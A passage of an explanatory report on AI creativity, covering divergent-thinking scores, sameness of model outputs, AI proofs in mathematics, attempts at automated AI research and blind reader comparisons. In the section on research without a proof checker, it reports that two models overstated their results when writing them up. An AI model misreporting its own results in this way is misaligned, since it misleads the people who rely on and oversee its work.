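Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, 2026) gave this test to a range of models, 500 times each, and compared their scores with those of 100,000 English-speaking people. GPT-4 scored above the human average, and Google's Gemini Pro scored level with it. In a wider set of models released up to June 2025, several scored above the human average, but none reached the mean score of the more creative half of the participants.

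If scores follow a bell curve, the mean of the top half of human scores lies at about the 79th percentile, so a model could outscore three-quarters of people and still fall below it. At its best setting, GPT-4's average was higher than 72% of the human scores.

Other studies put models higher or lower. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-4 outscored 96% of people when it always chose the most likely next word. That setting tends to give the same list every time, so the result mostly shows that GPT-4 could produce one very good list. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of 9,198 people with more than 215,000 model answers, in which people did slightly better on average. Together, the results put good models of that period around or above the average person and below the most creative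 people.

Newer models may not be much more original than earlier ones. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, tested 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger models scored higher, but the gains levelled off with size, both on the word test and in writing film synopses. Companies don't publish the sizes of models like GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the researchers relied on estimates.

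### What a word list leaves out

Psychologists trust the word test because people who score high on it also tend to score high on other creativity tests. There is some evidence of the same link in models. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on both the word test and an automatic measure of creative writing, though they say more research is needed on what the scores mean for models. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) doubt that the test measures creativity in models at all, because it rewards novelty without measuring whether an answer is appropriate. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, they compare models with two programs that have no creative ideas but produce the unrelated words the test rewards. One draws words at random from a dictionary, and the other uses the scoring method to aim for a high score.

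Every model that Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues tested scored higher when given the task's actual instructions than when asked for any ten words. But when Nakajima and colleagues used a version of the test that also measures appropriateness, the more advanced model families tended to give appropriate but less novel answers, and smaller models often scored as more creative.

The test also scores each list separately, so repeating words across lists doesn't lower the score. GPT-4-turbo put the word "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, and GPT-4 put "microscope" in 70%. The most common word among people was "car", which appeared in 1.4% of lists. This repetition isn't surprising, because each person takes the test once, while a model produces many lists with no memory of the earlier ones. But it also means that nearly all users who gave GPT-4-turbo this task would get a list containing "ocean".

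The parts of a story have to belong together, so writing one takes more than listing words with distant meanings. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also asked the three models that scored highest on the word test to write haiku and film synopses. Human writers scored clearly higher than both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a measure of how widely the meanings range within a text. The human samples came from a poetry website and a film database, so their writers were probably more practised than the average person who took the word test.

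### Cropley's ceiling

David Cropley, who studies creativity at the University of South Australia, has argued that the gap between models and the best people is permanent. His 2025 paper applies the standard definition, in which a creative product must be both original and effective, to the way a language model chooses its next word. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, sets out the reasoning. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is effective because it is so probable, and for the same reason it isn't novel. "Red wrench" is novel but makes little sense. Cropley therefore treats novelty as whatever effectiveness leaves over, and creativity as the product of the two. If *p* stands for effectiveness, then

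C = *p*(1 − *p*) = ¼ − (*p* − ½)²

The squared term can't be negative, so C has a maximum of 0.25, when *p* is 0.5. A very predictable choice with *p* at 0.9 scores 0.09. Cropley matches 0.25 to the boundary between amateur and professional creativity on an established scale of human achievement. In a statement from the University of South Australia (2025), he says that a skilled artist can occasionally produce something truly original and effective, but that "an LLM never will".

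The algebra is correct, but the ceiling comes from defining novelty as 1 minus effectiveness, which rules out work that is high in both. The same definitions would cap a novelist's score at 0.25, because each of her words also has some probability given the words before it. Yet Cropley allows only people, not models, to combine extreme novelty with extreme effectiveness.

The figure of 0.25 also depends on how the two properties are combined. With equal weights, Kim and Runco's formula gives the same balanced output a score of √0.25, or 0.5. Because changing the exponent can double the score, the score alone can't mark where professional performance begins.

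A more serious problem is the step from a word to a whole work, because a word's probability doesn't determine how effective it is there. In a story about heirs searching for a lost document, "the cat sat on the will" could be the best sentence on the page. The sentence is unlikely out of context, but not very surprising after three pages about the missing will. It is good because of its place in the plot, which the probability of one word doesn't measure.

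The probabilities of the words in a text also multiply. If every word of a 300-word story had a probability of one half, the probability of the whole story would be less than one in 10<sup>90</sup>. The formula would then give the story, like every other text of that length, almost perfect novelty but almost no effectiveness, and so a score of practically zero. An improbable string of words also doesn't have to contain a new idea, since a fresh retelling of Cinderella is just as improbable as a new plot.

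In Cropley's model, the system writes straight through and hands over the result. Dolan notes that the model doesn't cover every way of prompting or any editing by people. Writers rarely work that way, and language models don't have to either. Suppose only 2% of a language model's drafts are excellent. If it writes 100 independent drafts, there is an 87% chance that at least one is excellent (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>). A human or machine judge still has to recognise it, but can choose it for its plot or its jokes, however probable its words were.

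Google DeepMind's writing tool Fabula does something like this. Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fabula* how it can produce several candidates for a plot or scene by telling the model each time to avoid its earlier suggestions. A second prompt has the model act as an editor and list each candidate's strengths and weaknesses, and the program keeps the best. By their evaluations, this gives much better stories than a first draft but takes considerably longer. The result undermines any supposed limit on models' writing that assumes a single draft. It doesn't prove that search reaches a professional standard, and an AI critic can approve poor work, as the tests of freelance projects showed.

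Cropley's argument is more plausible as a warning about first drafts, because a model that writes what usually comes next will tend to write something ordinary. Only measurement can show how strong that tendency is, and several researchers have now measured it.

### How alike are the answers?

The best-known study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots. It used the cosine measure again, this time on whole answers. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, whereas random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

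Different models also wrote similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which have different developers, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise a phone case.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are a poor comparison. Two answers to the same question share a subject, a vocabulary and usually a format, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. Using answers from the original study, the researchers found that pairs with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs were above 0.8,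 compared with 61% of all same-question pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Same-question pairs were therefore two to three times as likely to score above 0.8 as pairs with clearly different ideas, which is a real excess but a much smaller one than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the study's most famous example. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time from 25 models formed two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label answers from 43 of the original study's models and found that 90% used the river, only about 3% used weaving, and the rest used a variety of rarer images. Among answers from 15 newer models, 80% used the river. These results correct the original description, but they don't make the models look any more inventive. Time was also one of the least varied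 of the twelve subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

Jiang and colleagues did not ask people for metaphors, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot on a crowdsourcing site, but gave up on the data because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Other studies do compare models with people, and their results favour people. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) found that different models' answers to standard creativity tests resembled each other much more than people's answers did, even after accounting for the structure of the responses.

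In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) made a similar comparison with fiction. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur writers, and collected popular stories that people had posted in reply to the same prompts. A judge then read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. When one of the two was by the same model as the first story, the judge picked it 80–90% of the time for most models, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the first story and one of the two others were written by people, the judge picked the human story 31% of the time.

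So a person's story usually had more in common with a model's story than with another person's. The leading models seem to write stories that resemble everyone's a little, much as the centre of a circle is closer to two points on opposite sides than those points are to each other. Most of the judging was automatic, but in a sample, the automatic judgments matched those of human judges 82% of the time, and the human judges agreed with each other 86% of the time.

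The models may also be growing more alike. Patel and colleagues compared 68 models from twelve companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the Alternative Uses Task, but only from about 0.34 to 0.32 on Jiang and colleagues' 100 everyday requests. Patel and colleagues measured each list of uses as a single block of text, so part of the larger fall could come from the lists becoming more similar in layout or length. The smaller fall is therefore a safer guide to how quickly models are converging.

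### Surprise in fiction

Similarity scores compare finished texts, but *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) examines how predictable the writing is from one sentence to the next. Sui took short stories from *The New Yorker* and from workshops for skilled writers. He gave 28 models each story up to a certain point, had them write the next sentence, and compared it with the author's.

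The basic measure is surprisal, −log<sub>2</sub>(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigns to a word. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits. The author's sentences were typically two to four times as surprising as the model's, as measured by each model's own probabilities.

Part of that gap is inevitable, because a model picks words it considers likely and then finds its own choices unsurprising. Sui therefore also measured how much the story so far raises the probability of the next sentence:

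log *P*(sentence, given the story so far) − log *P*(sentence alone)

This cancels much of a model's advantage in scoring its own words. Models still relied more on the preceding text, while human authors more often took turns that the text hadn't prepared for. The difference was about a quarter larger in creative writing than in essays or news reports.

The gap in surprisal usually widened with post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. One small Gemma model went from being 2.2 times less surprising than the *New Yorker* authors to 3.9 times less surprising. Post-training rewards clear and reliable answers, which suit medical advice but can make a story predictable. The gap barely changed for Llama and Mistral models, and in the OLMo 2 family it widened by 38% in the smallest model but only 8% in the largest.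 All the models in the main comparison had 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the gap could be larger or smaller for the leading models.

More surprising writing isn't necessarily better. Sui found correlations of only about 0.1 between these measures and quality, so surprise accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in quality scores. Those scores came from a model trained on experts' preferences, not from readers. In about a third of cases, quality rose with surprise up to a point and then fell.

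### The price of variety

The simplest way to get more varied text is to raise the temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. This raised GPT-4's score on the word test and reduced repetition. But unlike a story, a list of nouns doesn't have to make sense from one word to the next. Thennal and Hatzel found that neither a higher temperature nor instructions about what to avoid did much to make models' stories more varied.

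Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a subtler method that uses the model's confidence to set how unlikely a chosen word can be. With min-p, 81% of the pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.7. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers should also address the problem in training, so that users don't have to find the right settings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p is a weak test, because its inventors' own data show no gain in diversity.

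Schaeffer and colleagues had more success by changing the wording of the request. Telling models to write as a poet known for startling images nearly tripled a measure of how many independent ways the answers varied, from 44 to 120. The most common idea fell from 48% of the answers they could classify to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be due to chance. The share of answers they could not classify roughly doubled, to about 40%. The unclassified answers may have contained new ideas too strange to label, or old ideas in stranger words. The researchers did not test whether the answers were good.

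Models can also imitate different people. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) describes models that wrote metaphors while each imitating a particular person, sometimes in that person's native language. Using native languages made the metaphors more varied, but every simulated group's metaphors were still less varied than those of every human group. The simulated groups came close to human variety only when their writing became less fluent, while people's metaphors were both varied and fluent.

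That study measured fluency by perplexity, which rises with average surprisal. A high value therefore counts as a fault there, while Sui treats the same kind of unpredictability as a sign of literary richness. Both can be right, since a passage may be unpredictable because it is brilliant or because it is broken. Perplexity alone can't distinguish these cases, so readers still need to judge the results of a method that raises measured variety.

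### One model and millions of writers

AI can improve individual stories while reducing the variety among them. Patel and colleagues summarise an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which some writers received ideas from AI. Judges rated these writers' stories as more creative and better written than those of writers working alone, but the stories were also more alike. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* reports the same pattern across four studies of stories, jokes and solutions to environmental problems, with higher average quality but "fewer breakthrough outliers".

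An invented example shows how average quality can rise while the best work gets worse. Suppose 1,000 people write stories on their own, and the quality of their stories follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. The best story will typically score about 99. Now suppose they all use the same model, which raises the mean to 60 but cuts the standard deviation to 5. The typical story is ten points better, but the best now scores about 76. Most writers gain, as does anyone who reads a story at random, but people who read only the best story get a much worse one.

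Repetition also becomes a bigger problem as more people use a model. If 80% of answers compare time to a river, two people who ask for a metaphor have a 64% chance of both getting the river. Neither sees the other's answer, and each may be pleased with their own. The repetition mainly harms readers, who meet the same image again and again, so an individual writer has little reason to take it into account. Switching to another company's model wouldn't help much if its answers also usually compare time to a river.

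How far this has already happened is less certain, because most of these studies send every model the same short request. Real users add their own memories, characters and half-finished drafts, and reject what they don't like. Publishers and film studios also push human culture towards sameness by copying what has recently sold well. But writers who notice that other stories have started to sound alike have a good reason to do something different.

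The most creative people may have the least to gain from a model's ideas. Jay Olson, who developed the Divergent Association Task, suggests in the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* that people perhaps should not hand creative thinking over to models, since many people still outperform them. The metaphor study, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, reports the best collective results when people came up with the ideas, in their native language where possible, and AI only polished the wording.

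## What have models contributed to mathematics and science?

Proving a theorem that everyone else has failed to prove is about the most a mathematician can achieve, so the standard for discovery is the work of the best people in a field. AI reached that level in mathematics during 2026. Models have done much worse in research where nobody can check a result as conclusively.

### The argument from the Erdős problems

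Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of unsolved problems, which have become a popular test for AI. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten of them that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, didn't know about, as Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete "Embarrassing" Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president had wrongly announced that the model solved those ten problems itself.

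Models were soon solving some of the problems themselves. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at UCLA, suggested on Mastodon in January 2026 that AI was well suited to the long tail of obscure Erdős problems, many of which have straightforward solutions. This fitted the common view at the time that models mostly recombine known techniques very quickly. The mathematician Daniel Litt said the same month that models were at about the level of a contest problem, according to Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026).

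In May an unreleased OpenAI model settled a much better-known Erdős problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this number could grow only slightly faster than *n*. The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of pairs grows like *n* raised to a fixed power greater than 1. Mathematicians extracted the argument from a long transcript and rewrote it as a conventional proof.

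Bloom, who reviewed the output, thought the model had succeeded partly because most people had been trying to prove Erdős right. Gary Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* quotes Bloom crediting "superhuman levels of patience" and a wide knowledge of technical methods. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* adds that a mathematician got the same result from a model already on sale, so the discovery may have owed more to searching many problems than to a cleverer model. The theorem is still new, but this is a fair objection to using the result to measure progress between models.

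### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Some solve an open problem and others make substantial progress on one. People chose about 4,000 problems for the model to attempt and wrote the prompt. Nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

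One result is a new method for multiplying matrices (square tables of numbers), a task that takes up much of the world's computing. For two very large tables with *n* rows each, the best known method needed about *n*<sup>2.37</sup> steps. The model lowered the exponent to 2.25. With a million rows, that would cut the work by a factor of about five (*n*<sup>0.12</sup>) if both methods had the same fixed overheads, but their overheads differ, and nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. Another manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), writes that his wife had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

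Of the 372 problems, 127 came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof. It published the model's reasoning for only ten problems.

The model succeeded on about 9% of the problems it tried. OpenAI had picked problems that nobody had solved, so the human score on the same set was necessarily zero. Mercor's accounting tasks had the opposite bias, since their writers looked for things that models got wrong. Even allowing for OpenAI's selection, no mathematician has ever settled hundreds of open problems in so many fields within weeks. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist,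 had already said that AI rose during the year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to nearly that of a top researcher.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …

and extends to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Its zeros, the values of *s* at which it equals zero, determine how far the prime numbers stray from their expected frequency. Riemann thought that every zero has a real part of exactly ½, apart from a simple family at the negative even numbers. If no zero has a real part above some number θ, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below *x* is wrong by at most roughly *x*<sup>θ</sup>. With θ at ½, the estimate for a trillion is off by no more than about 1.1 million, out of some 37.6 billion primes.

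In August 2026, Claude proved that more than two-thirds of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line, where the Riemann hypothesis places all of them. The paper lists Claude as its author and attributes the argument to it. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the work. Anthropic says the theorem was an unintended result of a request to settle the whole hypothesis. Two Anthropic mathematicians studied the proof, and another employee worked with Claude to translate it into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs.

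OpenAI's October release included a proof of the "quasi-Riemann" hypothesis, which says that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above some fixed number less than 1. Earlier mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region that became ever thinner further up the imaginary axis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who proved the hypothesis would win an "instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The proof was one of the few October results that took more than one prompt.

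Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, produced the full proof on 20 November. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions.

Alpöge contributed substantially. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he was combining two very different ideas in a simplified setting and led Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then went well beyond him. The example he gives starts from Sergei Stepanov's argument for a related problem about polynomials instead of whole numbers. In its simplest form, Stepanov's method bounds the number of points, *N*, by building a polynomial that is zero *m* times over at each point. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so *N* can't exceed *d*/*m*.

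Mathematicians detect a repeated zero by taking a derivative, but whole numbers don't have one. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, which turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Each lift in a chain partly substitutes for a repeated zero. For a sum of length *X*, Claude proposed a chain of √*X* lifts, a suggestion Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports that Steven Strogatz of Cornell University called the partnership a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

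Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, which no person could read in full. A small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. A flawless proof can still prove the wrong statement, so other tools compared Alpöge's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis with the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors. Within a day, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof. Two of the checkers used come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate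 maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A person may have been close to proving the Riemann hypothesis without AI. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished proof of more than 900 pages that he had worked on for almost twelve years. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, finds it credible and without major gaps, although Masullo says it isn't fit to submit. If it holds up, the problem was within human reach, and AI mainly added speed, since Alpöge's timeline covers less than six weeks.

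### Exotic spheres

Topologists count two shapes as the same if one can be stretched into the other without tearing. A stricter standard also forbids creases and corners. In 1956 John Milnor found seven-dimensional spaces, now called exotic spheres, that match the ordinary sphere by the looser standard but not by the stricter one. In 1982 Michael Freedman proved that every plausible candidate for a four-dimensional sphere matches the ordinary one by the looser standard. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that they all meet the stricter standard too, so that four-dimensional exotic spheres don't exist. MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) traces this history.

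An unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in six papers dated 4 December 2026. The main paper, which is 177 pages long, constructs an infinite family of exotic spheres. It shows that each one can be matched continuously with the ordinary sphere, then uses Khovanov homology, a method from knot theory, to show that no such match can be smooth. The method must give the same result for two spaces that are smoothly the same, but its result for each exotic sphere differs from its result for the ordinary one.

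OpenAI also released a Lean proof that exotic spheres exist in four dimensions. IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证* notes that this proof takes a different route from the main paper and doesn't cover the claim that there are infinitely many such spheres. People had developed much of the underlying theory. Ciprian Manolescu of Stanford said the work contains new ideas and builds partly on his own research, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026).

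### How much of the recombination argument survives?

Models have now succeeded on the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of mathematicians had worked on, and not only on obscure problems that few people have tried. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Tao said in March that such problems are prized because solving them should take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. In October he guessed that people and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050. Either the proof contains something of the kind he described, or the problem needed less novelty than he thought.

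It is harder to say how new the ideas are. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof draws on many things that people had toyed with but never managed to put together. His first impression of the November proof was that it used "completely different ingredients". Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that his Oxford colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to tell how much of it is a conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques. Scientific American also found experts who said that two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August used other people's recent ideas without citing them properly.

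But "recombination" is a weak criticism of a proof that nobody else could assemble. When Tao described what the Riemann hypothesis required, he included connecting existing areas of mathematics, and human mathematicians win prizes for that. It is more useful to ask how hard each step was to find.

*Proof Perplexity* (2026) tries to measure this by testing whether a search program could recover a given step from a library of known results and the earlier steps of the proof, within a fixed search budget. Steps that are harder to recover count as more surprising. For Claude's August theorem, the researchers had to estimate the values by hand from the Lean version, because they couldn't rerun Claude's search. The results also depend on the library and the search budget, and a tedious calculation could score like an inspired idea. Still, the measure at least lets people argue about recombination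 with evidence.

The list of about 3,600 problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve would be better evidence, but OpenAI hasn't released it. The early-2026 argument would be stronger if most of these problems were ones that experts think need new concepts, and weaker if they were much like the problems the model solved.

In mathematics, people's lead is easiest to defend in building theories. A theory gives people concepts that explain why a result is true and help them with other problems. Negative numbers, for example, let people subtract three from two. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the Riemann proof, says mathematicians know it is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". Tao said "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. These complaints are about desirability.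 The proof is as reliable as a proof can be, and the theorem is new, but mathematicians mostly wanted an explanation.

Alpöge expects others to simplify the Riemann proof massively, and Maynard told *Nature* that it could rank among "the absolute pinnacles" of mathematics once people understand it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. AI results have also begun to contribute to further work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the May result inspired new developments, and Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof begins with an idea that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

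People have also chosen most of the problems. OpenAI supplied its model with 4,000 of them, and Alpöge had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. Claude's August theorem is a partial exception, because Claude found something worth proving while working towards a goal it couldn't reach. Famous problems are valuable partly because of what people invent in failed attempts to solve them. More than two dozen Fields medallists warned in an open letter that treating open problems as a benchmark may close off lines of enquiry without producing new questions or techniques.

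### Research without a proof checker

Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean, so someone has to test a new idea by designing an experiment, running it and deciding whether the result means anything. Epoch AI tested whether models could do this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking them to invent a method for training AI. The target was to match the improvement from a recent human method that the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of that improvement and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 60 to 70, GPT-5.6 Sol would have reached 61.5 and Fable 5 60.2. Both models also overstated their results when they wrote them up.

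In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers had not yet been published. The agents wrote and ran all the code themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate.

Older experiments suggest that a novel idea is easier to produce than a good one. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in language technology to write proposals, and had an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write others on the same topics. Reviewers who didn't know which were which gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. The researchers may not have been at their best, since on average they ranked the idea they submitted only in the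 top 43% of their own past ideas. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the AI generated on each topic were distinct.

For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues then had 43 researchers carry out the ideas. Each spent more than 100 hours on a randomly assigned proposal and wrote a short paper about it. In another round of blind reviews, scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones, and on several measures the human ideas moved ahead. Even the novelty scores fell further for the AI's ideas. A proposal can seem much more original before reviewers have experiments to look at. The AI's ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now very old, and today's models might produce ideas that hold up better.

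Better results in mathematics don't necessarily mean that models are more original there, because the same ability to produce ideas would give very different results in fields where mistakes are harder to detect. Suppose that one idea in a hundred is good. With a perfect checker, a model can keep trying until it finds a good one, and the failures use only computing time. If the checker instead accepts every good idea but also one bad idea in twenty, only about 17% of the ideas it accepts will be good, so most of the model's apparent discoveries will be wrong even though it is just as inventive as before.

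The comparison is also uneven because OpenAI's most impressive mathematics came from unreleased models, while Epoch tested publicly available ones. Epoch's test had no human baseline. It used a method that had already worked, and most researchers with the same budget might also have failed to invent it.

Epoch's results from two newer models are some evidence that originality wasn't the only obstacle. These models already knew of the human method, so they didn't have to invent it. They did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 but still didn't fully solve the task.

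## Do readers like what models write?

Unlike the correctness of a proof, the success of a short story depends on its readers. Researchers usually test AI writing in blind comparisons with human texts. The results depend on the readers' training and on how the researchers set up the model, and they can change when readers learn who wrote each text.

### Imitating fifty authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nearly all the writers were students or graduates of leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and models wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Both received the same brief, with 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the style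 and a summary of what the passage should contain. The writers earned $75 a passage and had no time limit.

Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage on the same subject and chose the better-written one. In a separate test, they also saw the author's original and chose the closer imitation. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people from Britain and the United States. Together they made 10,920 choices.

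In the first round the models had only the brief, an approach called prompting. For the second round the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, training a separate version further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained each version to turn the summaries back into its author's prose. They left the passages that the writers had to imitate out of the training data.

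The study reports its results as odds ratios. If readers choose the AI passage 58% of the time, the odds of choosing it are 58 to 42, or 1.38, and the odds of choosing the human passage are 42 to 58, or 0.72. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.9. A ratio of 1 means that readers have no overall preference, and a ratio below 1 favours the human. If *p* is the share of choices that go to the AI, then

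odds ratio = (*p* / (1 − *p*))²

Squaring makes readers' preferences look stronger than they are. A ratio of 16 means that readers choose the AI passage four times as often as the human one. The table gives both the ratios and the percentages. The percentages for prompted models were calculated with this formula.

| Readers and question | Prompted: odds ratio | Prompted: chose AI | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | Fine-tuned: chose AI |
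|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

Fine-tuning shifted the experts' preference from human writing to the AI's, while general readers slightly preferred the AI's writing even before fine-tuning. The experts' judgment of the fine-tuned passages' quality is the least certain of these results. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 63%, and it is based on only 30 AI passages, each compared with three human ones.

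A companion paper, Chakrabarty and Dhillon's *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), reports results that look more lopsided. Experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs when the models were prompted, and the AI passage in 62% after the models were fine-tuned. These figures count the majority verdict of three experts on each pair, which magnifies a preference. For example, if three independent judges each favoured the human passage 73% of the time, it would win a majority in about 82% of pairs.

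The experts seem to have disliked a recognisable AI style. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more machine-like Pangram rated a prompted passage, the less the experts liked it, whereas general readers didn't mind. Clichés explain about 16% of the link between Pangram's ratings and the experts' dislike, and all the features of style that Chakrabarty and colleagues measured explain about a quarter, so most of what put the experts off is still unclear.

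Fine-tuning a model on one author's work and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, whereas the writers would have charged $25,000 for the same length. An editor would still have to turn the raw text into a book.

The result is better evidence about short imitations than about literature. A passage of 450 words has little room for a plot, and the brief supplied the content, so neither the models nor the human writers had to think of a story. The models were compared with human imitations of famous authors such as Atwood, because readers might have recognised the authors' own prose. Mirowski and colleagues add that writers see imitating a style as a contrived task, since they mostly want to find their own.

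The comparison was also unequal after fine-tuning, because the model had trained on everything the author had published, while the writers had 20 excerpts and whatever they had read before. One writer later admitted seeing the task partly as paid work, so the writers may not have done their best. Judging one passage at a time also hides how alike models' stories are, which a reader notices only after reading several. All three models date from 2024, so experts might like current models' writing even without fine-tuning.

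### Newer models and other kinds of writing

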